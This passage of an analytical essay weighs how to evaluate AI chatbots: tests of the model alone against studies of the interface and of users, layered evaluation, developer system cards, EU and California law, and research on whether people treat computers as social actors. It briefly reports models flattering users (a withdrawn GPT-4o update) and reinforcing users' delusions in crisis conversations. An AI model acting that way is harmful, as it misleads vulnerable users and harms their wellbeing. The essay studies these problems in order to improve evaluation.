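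Ibrahim and colleagues also object that current tests assume a single, universal user. Researchers or paid online workers write most of the prompts, whereas real users differ in expertise, language and state of mind. Models adapt to those differences. The paper cites studies in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seemed to be asking, and responded with more toxicity to African American English than to Standard American English. Evaluators could test for both by varying the prompts, but that wouldn't show them how different users respond to the same reply. Brazilian and Japanese participants had contrasting reactions to a human-like chatbot, which suggests that users' responses vary too.

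Their other complaint is about validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A grader can recognise illegal content by reading it, but finding manipulative language in a transcript doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision. To show that, researchers have to measure people's beliefs, feelings or actions, such as whether they follow a suggestion or disclose something private when the system asks.

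Evaluating a model with its interface does not require a human participant in every test. Ibrahim and colleagues count a test as interactive if it follows how a conversation develops and how that affects the user. An automated test with a simulated user can qualify if researchers have checked its results against real people. A study in which people judge isolated replies is still static. They also suggest that once an experiment has linked a pattern in the text to an effect on people, evaluators may be able to look for that pattern with a cheap static test. Their example is AnthroBench, which Ibrahim also worked on.

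That concession gives model-only testing an important role, but the paper doesn't discuss whether a connection between words and effects that researchers establish in one interface holds in another. If a phrase raises trust slightly in a text box and a great deal in Nora's voice, a static test calibrated on the text box will underestimate the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues draw their examples from text conversations, where the data are richest, and say their principles could extend to other media. Their case for studying people over time is strong, but it supports testing the interface only if the effects they describe depend on the interface.

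### An argument about misuse

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. The essay is mainly about misuse, so it supports combined evaluation less directly than its title suggests.

The essay's central example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary questions about bioengineering. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the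 model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they still see some value in testing and aligning models.

In Nora's case, the evaluator lacks information about the user's reaction, whereas the phisher hides facts that the model would need in order to refuse. Nora's face can mislead a user even if nobody hides anything from the model, and telling the model about the face wouldn't make its forty words about the tooth any more accurate.

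Narayanan and Kapoor also place overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice outside their essay's scope, and say that to understand such harms "studying models makes sense". A man who takes a chatbot's word about a cracked tooth is relying on medical advice, so citing the essay as an argument for testing Nora applies it to a case it excludes. If anything, the essay supports studying the model in such cases.

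Their example of a useful model study was an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about the American election incorrectly. But Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, a follow-up to tests of the models' API versions that January, found that the Claude and ChatGPT products sometimes answered more accurately than the APIs had. When asked where to vote in the postcode 19121, the ChatGPT product gave a specific government website and a working phone number. The API version had given vote.org, which the project's experts marked as inaccurate because it isn't an official source. The product test came later, so an updated model may explain some of the improvement, but a voter using ChatGPT would still have received the government website.

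## The case for separate tests at separate levels

Proof News's two sets of results are compatible because one describes models reached through an API and the other describes products. A third position in the dispute, based on differences like this one, is that model tests, user studies and monitoring after release should be kept separate because each can measure something the others can't. A benchmark can show how often a model gives bad dental advice, but measuring how often people follow that advice requires a user study, and measuring its effect on a country's dental health requires records from long after the release.

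### One harm in three layers

The best-known version of this scheme comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters, so it is slightly wider than the model as Sun and colleagues define it. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system and what happens to them. The systemic impact layer covers the larger structures the system becomes part of, from one clinic to an economy.

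Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often the system produces false statements. The human interaction layer covers whether those statements mislead anybody, which depends on who reads them, the setting, and features of the application, such as whether it clearly labels AI-generated content. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that people believe made-up stories more readily on video than in text, a difference that counting false statements would not reveal. Damage to public knowledge or to trust in the news depends on further conditions, such as whether a society has institutions that check facts, which an evaluator can study only at the systemic layer.

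In this scheme Nora's face and nine-second wait are matters for the human interaction layer, and so is a warning label.

Some harms are too small to find in a user study and still large across a population. Suppose that 30% of people with a toothache skip the dentist, and that Nora's manner raises this by 0.2 percentage points. Among a million such users, that is 2,000 extra people with untreated teeth. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of participants each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d from a starting rate p:

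n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.002² = 840,000

No laboratory will recruit 1.7 million people with toothache. A company with a very popular app might have that many among its users, but it would still need to find out which of them went to the dentist.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and Weidinger and colleagues rank none above the others. The layers also overlap. For example, a tester who tries to trick a system into misbehaving is measuring its capabilities, but if researchers also record how hard the tester had to work, they learn something about human interaction.

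Weidinger and colleagues want separate tests, but they also want someone to combine the results, so their work only partly supports keeping the levels strictly apart. They take their approach from system safety, a school of safety engineering that developed in opposition to checking each component and treating the combined results as a verdict on the whole system. They consider that older method unfit for settings where people and software interact freely.

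A better argument for strict separation is that some comparisons are possible at only one level. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent AI research lab, published a test of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. The test included more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. Using the same simulated users across models allowed comparisons that Transluce points out are impossible in ordinary use, where no two conversations are the same. Simulating the users also kept real people in crisis out of the experiment.

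When tested through their APIs, recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, while the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce couldn't test the older models in the apps because the developers no longer offer them there. If evaluators had accepted only tests of the full product, they couldn't measure the improvement now.

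### What the 2023 survey counted

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, and sorted them by layer. Of these evaluations, 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer.

Three quarters of the evaluations examined text. Only four examined audio and none video, so a talking character like Nora would have had very few tests. Even popular subjects had thin coverage. The survey found 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, but 60 used only text, and 17% dealt with the link between occupation and two genders.

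The percentages are three years old, and they count a benchmark that a team can write in weeks the same as a hospital field study that may take a year. The survey also left out companies' unpublished tests, which probably include many comparisons of product designs. The three layers don't necessarily need equal shares of the evaluations, but 9.1% is low for the only layer that can show whether people believe what they read.

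The more recent audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues can't update these figures, because they picked 16 benchmarks for relevance rather than attempting a census. But it gives a reason to doubt that more tests would be enough. Of the four benchmarks in the audit that test interaction, only CURATe got the top score for adapting to an individual user, only Common Ground for correcting misunderstandings, and only τ-bench for realistic workflow. Each measures one slice of interaction, and in the paper's words "the slices do not compose", which suggests that tests at separate levels would be hard to combine too.

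### What the large developers test in 2026

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards are the clearest about which configuration the company tested. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran safety tests through the API with no system prompt and also on claude.ai, its consumer app, where the safety instructions in the prompt improved the results. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. The instructions on claude.ai improved these results too.

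The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contains the best practical argument for reporting the model's results separately from the app's. Anthropic found that the new model had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on the training of future models. The updated prompt protects people who use claude.ai, but a company that builds a product like Nora through the API gets the model without that prompt and has to write its own. Scoring only the app would have hidden the fault from that company, while scoring only the model would have exaggerated the danger to people on claude.ai.

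Neither configuration includes a person. This is a serious limitation when testing for emotional reliance, because there is no user who could come to depend on the chatbot for comfort or company.

OpenAI introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement in what ChatGPT writes, but it doesn't measure how many users became less dependent.

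OpenAI's 2026 cards have more elaborate tests of mental health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with simulated users designed to be difficult, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed experts created the benchmark and that it covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. These test the model better than fixed prompts do, but a simulated user has no friends, so the tests can't show whether attachment to the chatbot would lead a real person to neglect theirs.

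Anthropic's published tests of user wellbeing have the same limit. In one set of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. It ran these wellbeing tests without Claude's system prompt. It has also tested whether the model could recover in real conversations that had already become worrying. Using real conversations makes the input more realistic, but Anthropic is still grading Claude's next reply.

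Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists safeguards in training, safeguards that operate while the model is running, and monitoring after launch, which it pairs with account enforcement. Enforcement is a sensible response to someone who uses Gemini to plan an attack, but it would be a poor response to a user who had become too attached to the model.

Outside testers have started to compare the levels directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differed from their APIs. Transluce found that the models weren't generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that direct users to crisis services. This contrasts with the improvements Anthropic found on claude.ai, but Anthropic's tests covered many kinds of harmful requests, while Transluce's covered mental health.

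The banners show how the levels differ. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic says it uses classifiers, programs that recognise signs of crisis and bring up support in real time. A transcript of the model's words may omit the banner. A test of the app can confirm that it appears, but only research with people can establish whether anyone calls the number.

A verdict on the finished product has the opposite weakness. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested that version of ChatGPT extensively and found failures in five key areas. Parents can use that result as it stands, but it doesn't show engineers which part of the product to repair.

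### Model providers and product operators in law

European and Californian law place duties at different levels. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their testing and to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

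Other parts of the Act apply to the product. Article 50 requires providers of systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A company that licensed a model and sold it under the name Nora would be the provider of that system, even though it hadn't trained the model. Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

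California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and puts its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The first annual reports to the state are due in July 2027.

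The two approaches suit different failures. A regulator who wants a model's tendency to deceive corrected everywhere should go to the company that trained it, while one who wants teenagers to see a reminder every three hours should go to the operator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both train models and operate products. But neither Article 50 nor SB 243 requires operators to test with users whether adding a face or a delay to the interface makes people more likely to follow bad advice. The model's provider can't easily run such tests itself, because it may never see the operator's interface.

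### Harms that need both the model and the interface

The main objection to separate testing is that if one team is responsible for the model and another for the interface, both teams' tests can miss a harm that arises only when the two are combined.

This can happen even when both teams work carefully. In an invented example, the interface team finds that users follow 10% of the model's blatant errors and 80% of its plausible ones. The model team then retrains the model. The retraining corrects 20 blatant errors per thousand questions, but makes another 20 plausible because they are now better written.

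| Per 1,000 questions | Blatant errors | Plausible errors | All errors | Errors that users follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| New model | 20 | 60 | 80 | 2 + 48 = 50 |

The model team reports a fifth fewer errors. The interface team has changed nothing, so it keeps its old result, that users follow 38% of the system's errors. Anyone who multiplies the two reports will expect users to follow about 30 errors per thousand questions, when they actually follow 50. Both teams' measurements were correct when they made them. The mistake was to assume that the rate at which people follow errors belongs to the interface, when it also depends on which errors the model makes:

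errors followed = sum over kinds of error of (number of that kind × share that users follow)

Real products can behave in a similar way. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote instructions to help users check answers. The instructions greatly changed one model's replies but made no difference to another's, so a team that had tested them only on the first model would have been wrong to expect the same effect on the second.

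The usual reply is that the handover is at fault, and that the company could fix it without merging the two teams. The model team could give the interface team a sample of the new model's errors, and the interface team could show them to users again. The company could also give one person responsibility for the final figure of 50 and the authority to delay the release.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned something close to this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in 2024. ARIA tests applications at three levels. Model testing checks what an application can do, red teaming has people try to make it break its rules, and field testing has people use it as they ordinarily would. In one pilot scenario, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. Because the same application goes through all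 three levels, evaluators can check whether a fault that took a red-teamer an hour to provoke also appears in normal use.

I find it hard to say how much of the original position survives that reply.

Once the interface team shows users the current model's own errors, its study is effectively a combined evaluation. Only the company's reporting is still separate, with one figure for the model's errors and another for how often people follow them. That separation is worth keeping, because nobody could tell from a single figure of 50 which of the two had changed.

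### Whose interests usage data measure

Monitoring after release is supposed to catch what earlier tests missed. Companies have plenty of usage data and A/B tests to draw on. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. As experiments, A/B tests have advantages over laboratory studies because the users are real, they are assigned to versions at random, and the groups can be large enough to detect very small effects.

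A/B tests are weak evidence here because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues object, they mostly compare versions on the company's own goals. Someone with a cracked tooth who gets good advice may close the app and phone a dentist, while someone who gets vague, soothing advice may come back to Nora every evening for a week. If the company counts visits, the version that gives vague advice will score higher. Users' approval can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, although users had seemed to like it in A/B tests.

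Return visits are some evidence that a product helps people, since they also abandon products that don't. But visits can rise because users are satisfied or because they have become dependent, and more data on visits won't show which. To find out, a company could keep the random assignment but measure a different outcome, for instance by asking a sample of users a week later whether they had seen a dentist or whether they regretted following the advice. Such surveys cost money and many people ignore them, but they would measure something that matters to the user whether or not it benefits the company.

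California's law requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, which will provide one figure unrelated to engagement. Even that figure will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the operator got better at noticing them, or if the software started mistaking song lyrics for signs of distress.

Usage data can also improve the tests at other levels. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. It then published a dataset describing those conversations, along with a template of its legal agreements with the developers so that other researchers can see the terms of its access.

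## Whether people treat computers as social actors

The three positions disagree partly because they assume different things about users. If people treat a chatbot much as they treat a search engine, Nora's face is decoration and a transcript preserves most of what an evaluator needs. If they respond to it partly as they would to a person, the face and the nine-second wait could change what they do with the same forty words. (A cue can also work without any social response. A wait might raise trust because it looks like thorough computation, for example.)

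The best-known evidence that people respond socially to computers comes from experiments that Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues ran in the 1990s. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on 35 studies to argue that people treat computers, television and other media as they treat real people and places. CASA is the part of that thesis that concerns computers. The researchers would take a published finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again. Psychologists knew, for instance, that people like those who praise them even when the praise is unearned, so one study had a computer flatter its users.

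### Responding without believing

Reeves and Nass claimed that people respond socially to computers automatically, even when they know a computer isn't human. Through nearly all of human evolution, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people evolved to respond without checking. Someone can override the response, as a viewer does by repeating "it's only a movie" during a horror film, but that takes effort and tends to fail when the person is tired or busy. Reeves and Nass thought people rarely believe that an object is human. They used the word "anthropomorphism" only for that mistaken belief, which is narrower than what most researchers now mean by it.

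If they were right, asking users whether they think Nora is a person reveals little about Nora's influence on them. Legally required notices that users are talking to an AI would correct a belief that most users don't hold, and might not change how users respond to it.

The claim is hard to test by asking participants, because the theory predicts that they will deny responding socially even when they do. Experimenters therefore need to find a behaviour that would make little sense unless the person were responding socially, and Reeves and Nass chose politeness.

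### The politeness experiment

People usually speak more kindly about someone's performance when that person asks than when a third party does. To test whether people are equally polite to computers, the researchers took each participant through four steps.

1. **Tutoring.** A computer displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Participants rated how much they already knew about each one. They believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20.
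2. **Testing.** The computer asked 12 multiple-choice questions. Participants thought these had correct answers, which they didn't.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told everyone that they had got the same eight questions right, and it praised its own teaching. This made it obvious what a polite person would say next.
4. **Rating.** Some participants rated the session on the same computer, using adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Others answered the same questions on an identical computer elsewhere.

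The researchers removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The screen showed no face, the machine had no voice, and the program called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

Participants who rated a computer on that same computer gave it 5.6 on an index of positive ratings, while those who moved to another computer to rate it gave it 4.5. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, as they would if people were being polite rather than candid. Afterwards, all the participants said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. The difference is hard to explain as an effort to spare the programmer's feelings, a possibility Reeves and Nass also considered, because participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both and so had as much reason to be polite on the second.

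The experiment's weakness is its small size, with about ten people in each condition. The reported difference is roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is huge for an effect of this kind. With groups that small, only differences above about 0.9 standard deviations are statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, the experiment could have detected it only by overestimating it at least threefold.

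Reeves and Nass also repeated the experiment with a computer that spoke. People were again more polite to the machine that asked about itself, but they responded no more socially to the voice than they had to text. Reeves and Nass concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially. This result weakens the use of CASA as an argument for testing the interface. If plain text already produces the full social response, giving Nora a voice adds nothing to it, and a model-only test loses little by leaving the voice out.

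### A replication thirty years later

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the text version at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Of the 132 participants, 74 rated the session on the same computer and 58 on an identical one next door. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. The standard measure of such a difference is

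d = (mean rating on same computer − mean rating on different computer) / standard deviation

and here d was −0.03. The variation in the ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for d is about −0.37 to 0.31. This rules out anything close to the original effect, but not a small effect such as 0.2.

Reeves and Nass wrote that "all people" respond socially to media, automatically and unconsciously, and that experience makes no difference. The replication is good evidence against that universal claim, but it did not test faces or voices, which Heyselaar, like the original researchers, left out. It contradicted the idea that minimal cues are enough to produce a social response. That idea was also the reason to think a voice adds nothing, so there is now more reason to test the interface. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*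 (2026) interprets the replication similarly and asks which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again.

### Novelty and the cloud

Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and then displayed praise for its own teaching was unfamiliar. In later research that Heyselaar cites, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who chatted with a bot over three weeks liked it less each time. If novelty is the explanation, today's chatbots will lose their social effect too, and a trial with first-time users will overstate Nora's influence on someone who has used the app for a year.

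The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Heyselaar sorts earlier studies by whether the technology was new at the time, and counts Amazon's Alexa in 2020 as novel but a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar. Heyselaar seems to have made this classification with the results in mind. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, cite a 2004 experiment in which experienced computer users responded more warmly to a computer's flattery than inexperienced ones did, the opposite of what novelty would predict. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey, heavy and light users of AI didn't differ significantly in how human they found a chatbot. Ratings did vary with age, rising until about fifty and then falling. However, these ratings are conscious opinions, and CASA is about responses that people don't notice.

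*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons to expect CASA to hold for language models: they are still new, and they provide richer social cues than a desktop computer. Only studies that follow people long enough for the novelty to wear off can separate these explanations, because social cues such as fluent and attentive replies will remain.

Heyselaar also suggests that the participants were polite to both computers. People now often assume that machines share data through the cloud, so they may have thought that the first computer would receive what they typed into the second. The scores fit this, since both groups' 5.7 is close to the 5.6 that the original participants gave when answering on the computer they were rating, and well above the 4.5 they gave when answering elsewhere. But Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutor more than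 Stanford students did in the 1990s.

A third group that rated the session on paper would have helped test the cloud explanation, since few people would expect answers on paper to reach the computer. The original research included such a group, but Heyselaar dropped it because paper also differs from a screen in other ways, so the explanation remains untested.

### Rules learned from machines, and stronger and weaker cues

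Some researchers had already proposed revising CASA before the replication failed. In *Building a stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue that people, technologies and the ways people use them have all changed since the 1990s. The original theory holds that people apply the rules of human conversation to machines, but Gambino and colleagues suggest that people may develop separate rules from their experience with machines. For example, someone who has used many customer-service bots may have learned that three moving dots mean "loading", and may not feel the anticipation they would feel while a friend was typing.

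On this account, researchers can't predict the effect of Nora's dots from the psychology of human conversation. They have to test the dots on people who use chatbots, and retest them as habits change. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) add in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the CASA experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot with a memory also adapts to its user.

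Lombard and Xu keep more of the original theory but divide the cues by strength. Their primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape, any of which can produce a social response by itself. Secondary cues, which include language, movement and a machine-sounding voice, are weaker and may have no effect. In their account, strong cues tend to produce an unthinking social response, while a person who responds socially to an object with few cues, such as a driver who names a car, usually does so deliberately.

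If this ranking is right, the strongest cues are in the interface and are missing from a transcript. The desktop experiment, which relied on language alone, would also be a poor guide to a product with a face. But Lombard and Xu acknowledge that researchers don't yet have the evidence to rank individual cues, and some findings don't fit the ranking well. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, for instance, wording alone had a large effect on trust. In another experiment, which Lombard and Xu describe, adding cartoon characters made a computer seem more trustworthy but didn't make its flattery more effective.

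Their theory is also hard to refute. Under it, every media technology has at least some potential to evoke a social response, and the response varies with the person and the setting. An experiment that found no response would therefore be very weak evidence against the theory. The theory is useful as a list of cues to test, but it can't predict which of them will matter.

### Comparisons with human partners

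A direct way to test whether "media equal real life" is to give people the same task with a human partner and with an artificial one. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 such studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which the two partners performed equally well. The artificial partners included robots, virtual characters and chatbots. The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations, with a negative number meaning a weaker response to the machine.

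| Response | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity and other helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust as people act on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

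The first row contradicts a literal reading of the media equation, since people are clearly less generous to machines than to people. Politeness toward a computer tutor is probably closer to generosity than to trust, so the failed replication fits this pattern fairly well. The equal levels of trust don't show that people were responding socially, since a driver can rely on a navigation system as much as on a passenger with a map without having any feelings about the system.

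The review also found that people liked the machine less than the human, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the two looked different. When their appearances matched, the gap was 0.06 and no longer significant. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern, although the partners performed equally well. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and the review found no similarly robust effect of appearance on trust.

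Research on customers also suggests that people treat computers partly as social actors. According to Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, two meta-analyses found that customers react worse to automated agents than to human ones, but the difference is smaller than researchers had assumed and appears mainly in customers' feelings and perceptions. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), who conducted one of the meta-analyses, describe automated agents as hybrids that give people a sense of dealing with both someone humanlike and a machine.

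*Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies covering 54,917 participants. Social presence was strongly associated with satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and less strongly with psychological wellbeing. Nora's maker would therefore have a commercial reason to increase social presence, whether or not it helped users. The effects of social presence were weaker in long-term relationships, as the novelty explanation would predict, and in emotionally charged encounters.

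People's beliefs about whether they are talking to a human seem to matter more than Reeves and Nass allowed. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in text conversations designed to build closeness quickly. The AI created more closeness than human partners did in the emotionally engaging conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Such a label is a display-only cue if the model never receives it, and a transcript of the conversation might well omit it.

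But knowing that the partner is a machine doesn't entirely remove the social response. UX Magazine's *Your users know its a machine* describes three experiments by Santiago Castiello and colleagues. In each, about 100 people chatted briefly with two versions of a GPT-4 model that had different psychological profiles. People felt closer to the version that resembled them. Similarity also attracts people to one another, and *The Media Equation* used that rule as an example of what might carry over to machines. The researchers created the similarity by instructing the model, so an evaluator could find it in the model's words.

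### Human-like design across countries

In cross-national experiments published in December 2025, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested several of these ideas on a modern chatbot. Their survey covered Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The later experiment, with 400 people per country, covered all of these except Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Participants chatted in their own language for at least four minutes and knew they were talking to an AI.

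The survey shows why researchers are wary of asking people directly. When a questionnaire offered the option, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not. The questionnaire may have prompted an opinion that most participants hadn't formed.

The experiment's package of human-like design features included both interface and text features. The picture of a person or a robot, the name and the varying response speed were part of the interface, while the slang, emojis and uneven reply lengths were part of the text. The researchers varied sociable conversation separately. It was entirely in the text and included asking follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

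According to the paper's abstract, human-like design raised ratings of human likeness in every country. In the country-level results, however, the most human-like version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects.

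Human-like design also led people to send more messages (d = 0.25), though one of the paper's captions attributes the result to longer messages instead. If the number of messages follows a bell curve, a random user of the human-like version would send more than a random user of the plain one about 57% of the time. The chatbot also wrote more without being told to, and the researchers suggest that each side encouraged the other. A test that gives every version the same prewritten user messages would miss this effect, because the design changed what users typed.

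Making the chatbot more human-like didn't raise trust overall. In the game that measured trust, participants started with 100 points, worth real money. Any points they sent to the chatbot tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. The difference between the most and least human-like versions was almost zero (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out one as large as 0.2. The null result is convincing for this game, but the researchers had told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which would make most people cautious however friendly it seemed.

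Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on seeming competent, and the human-like versions seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plain one. Consistent with this, Kadambi and colleagues found that competence mattered far more to trust than warmth did.

In Brazil, where reported trust did rise, participants were also more inclined to use the human-like chatbot again and to see it as a friend. The evidence for these effects is weaker than for the overall result. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Chance is a less likely explanation because several outcomes rose together in Brazil, though people who like a chatbot tend to rate it highly on everything. A new experiment in Brazil could check the finding,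 and it would be more useful here if it kept the words the same and varied only the picture, the name or the wait.

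## How response delays and typing indicators change users' judgements

Response delay is the easiest of those three features to vary by itself. An experimenter can hold back a finished reply for any length of time without changing the model or its instructions. If delays had no effect on users' judgements, the case for testing the interface would lose its simplest example.

Researchers usually control the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply.

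### Two, nine and twenty seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of response delays using GPT-4o and 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply, watching a pulsing cursor. The text then streamed at the same speed for everyone. Some participants did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

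On a seven-point scale, participants rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9-second waits and 6.11 after 20-second waits. The 2-second group differed significantly from the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants also rated usefulness higher after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 seconds (6.19). The difference in thoughtfulness between 2 and 9 seconds was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. After a standard correction for testing seven ratings, the thoughtfulness result would be borderline significant and the usefulness result would no longer be significant.

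The wait had no significant effect on trust, which participants rated with a single statement about the information the assistant provided. Nor did it significantly affect how many prompts they sent or how often they copied text. But with about 80 people per waiting time, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one on thoughtfulness. The behavioural result is also hard to apply outside the experiment, because participants had to finish the tasks even if the wait annoyed them. The researchers couldn't measure overreliance because they didn't plant any mistakes in the replies.

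The share of people who noticed a delay rose from 27% in the 2-second group to 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed one and described its effect, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating, and another 14% suspected a technical fault. One of those who suspected a fault said the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

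Network conditions sometimes lengthened the wait, so Tan and colleagues excluded the 63 people whose median wait was more than 20% above the assigned one. They used a percentage because people seem to perceive time proportionally, so an extra second matters more after 2 seconds than after 20. But this allowed the median wait to run over by only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, compared with 4 seconds in the 20-second group.

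The rule removed about a fifth of the people who otherwise qualified. If it mostly removed people with slow connections from the 2-second group, those who remained may have differed from the other groups in ways that affected their ratings. The final groups had 79, 80 and 81 people, so either the exclusions were spread fairly evenly or more people had started in the 2-second group. Repeating the analysis with everyone in their original group would show whether the exclusions mattered.

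### What users are used to

Earlier research on customer service chatbots also found benefits from delayed replies. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared a chatbot that replied almost instantly with one that took longer when its reply or the customer's message was more complex. The delays made the chatbot seem more human, increased social presence (the sense of being in contact with someone) and made customers more satisfied.

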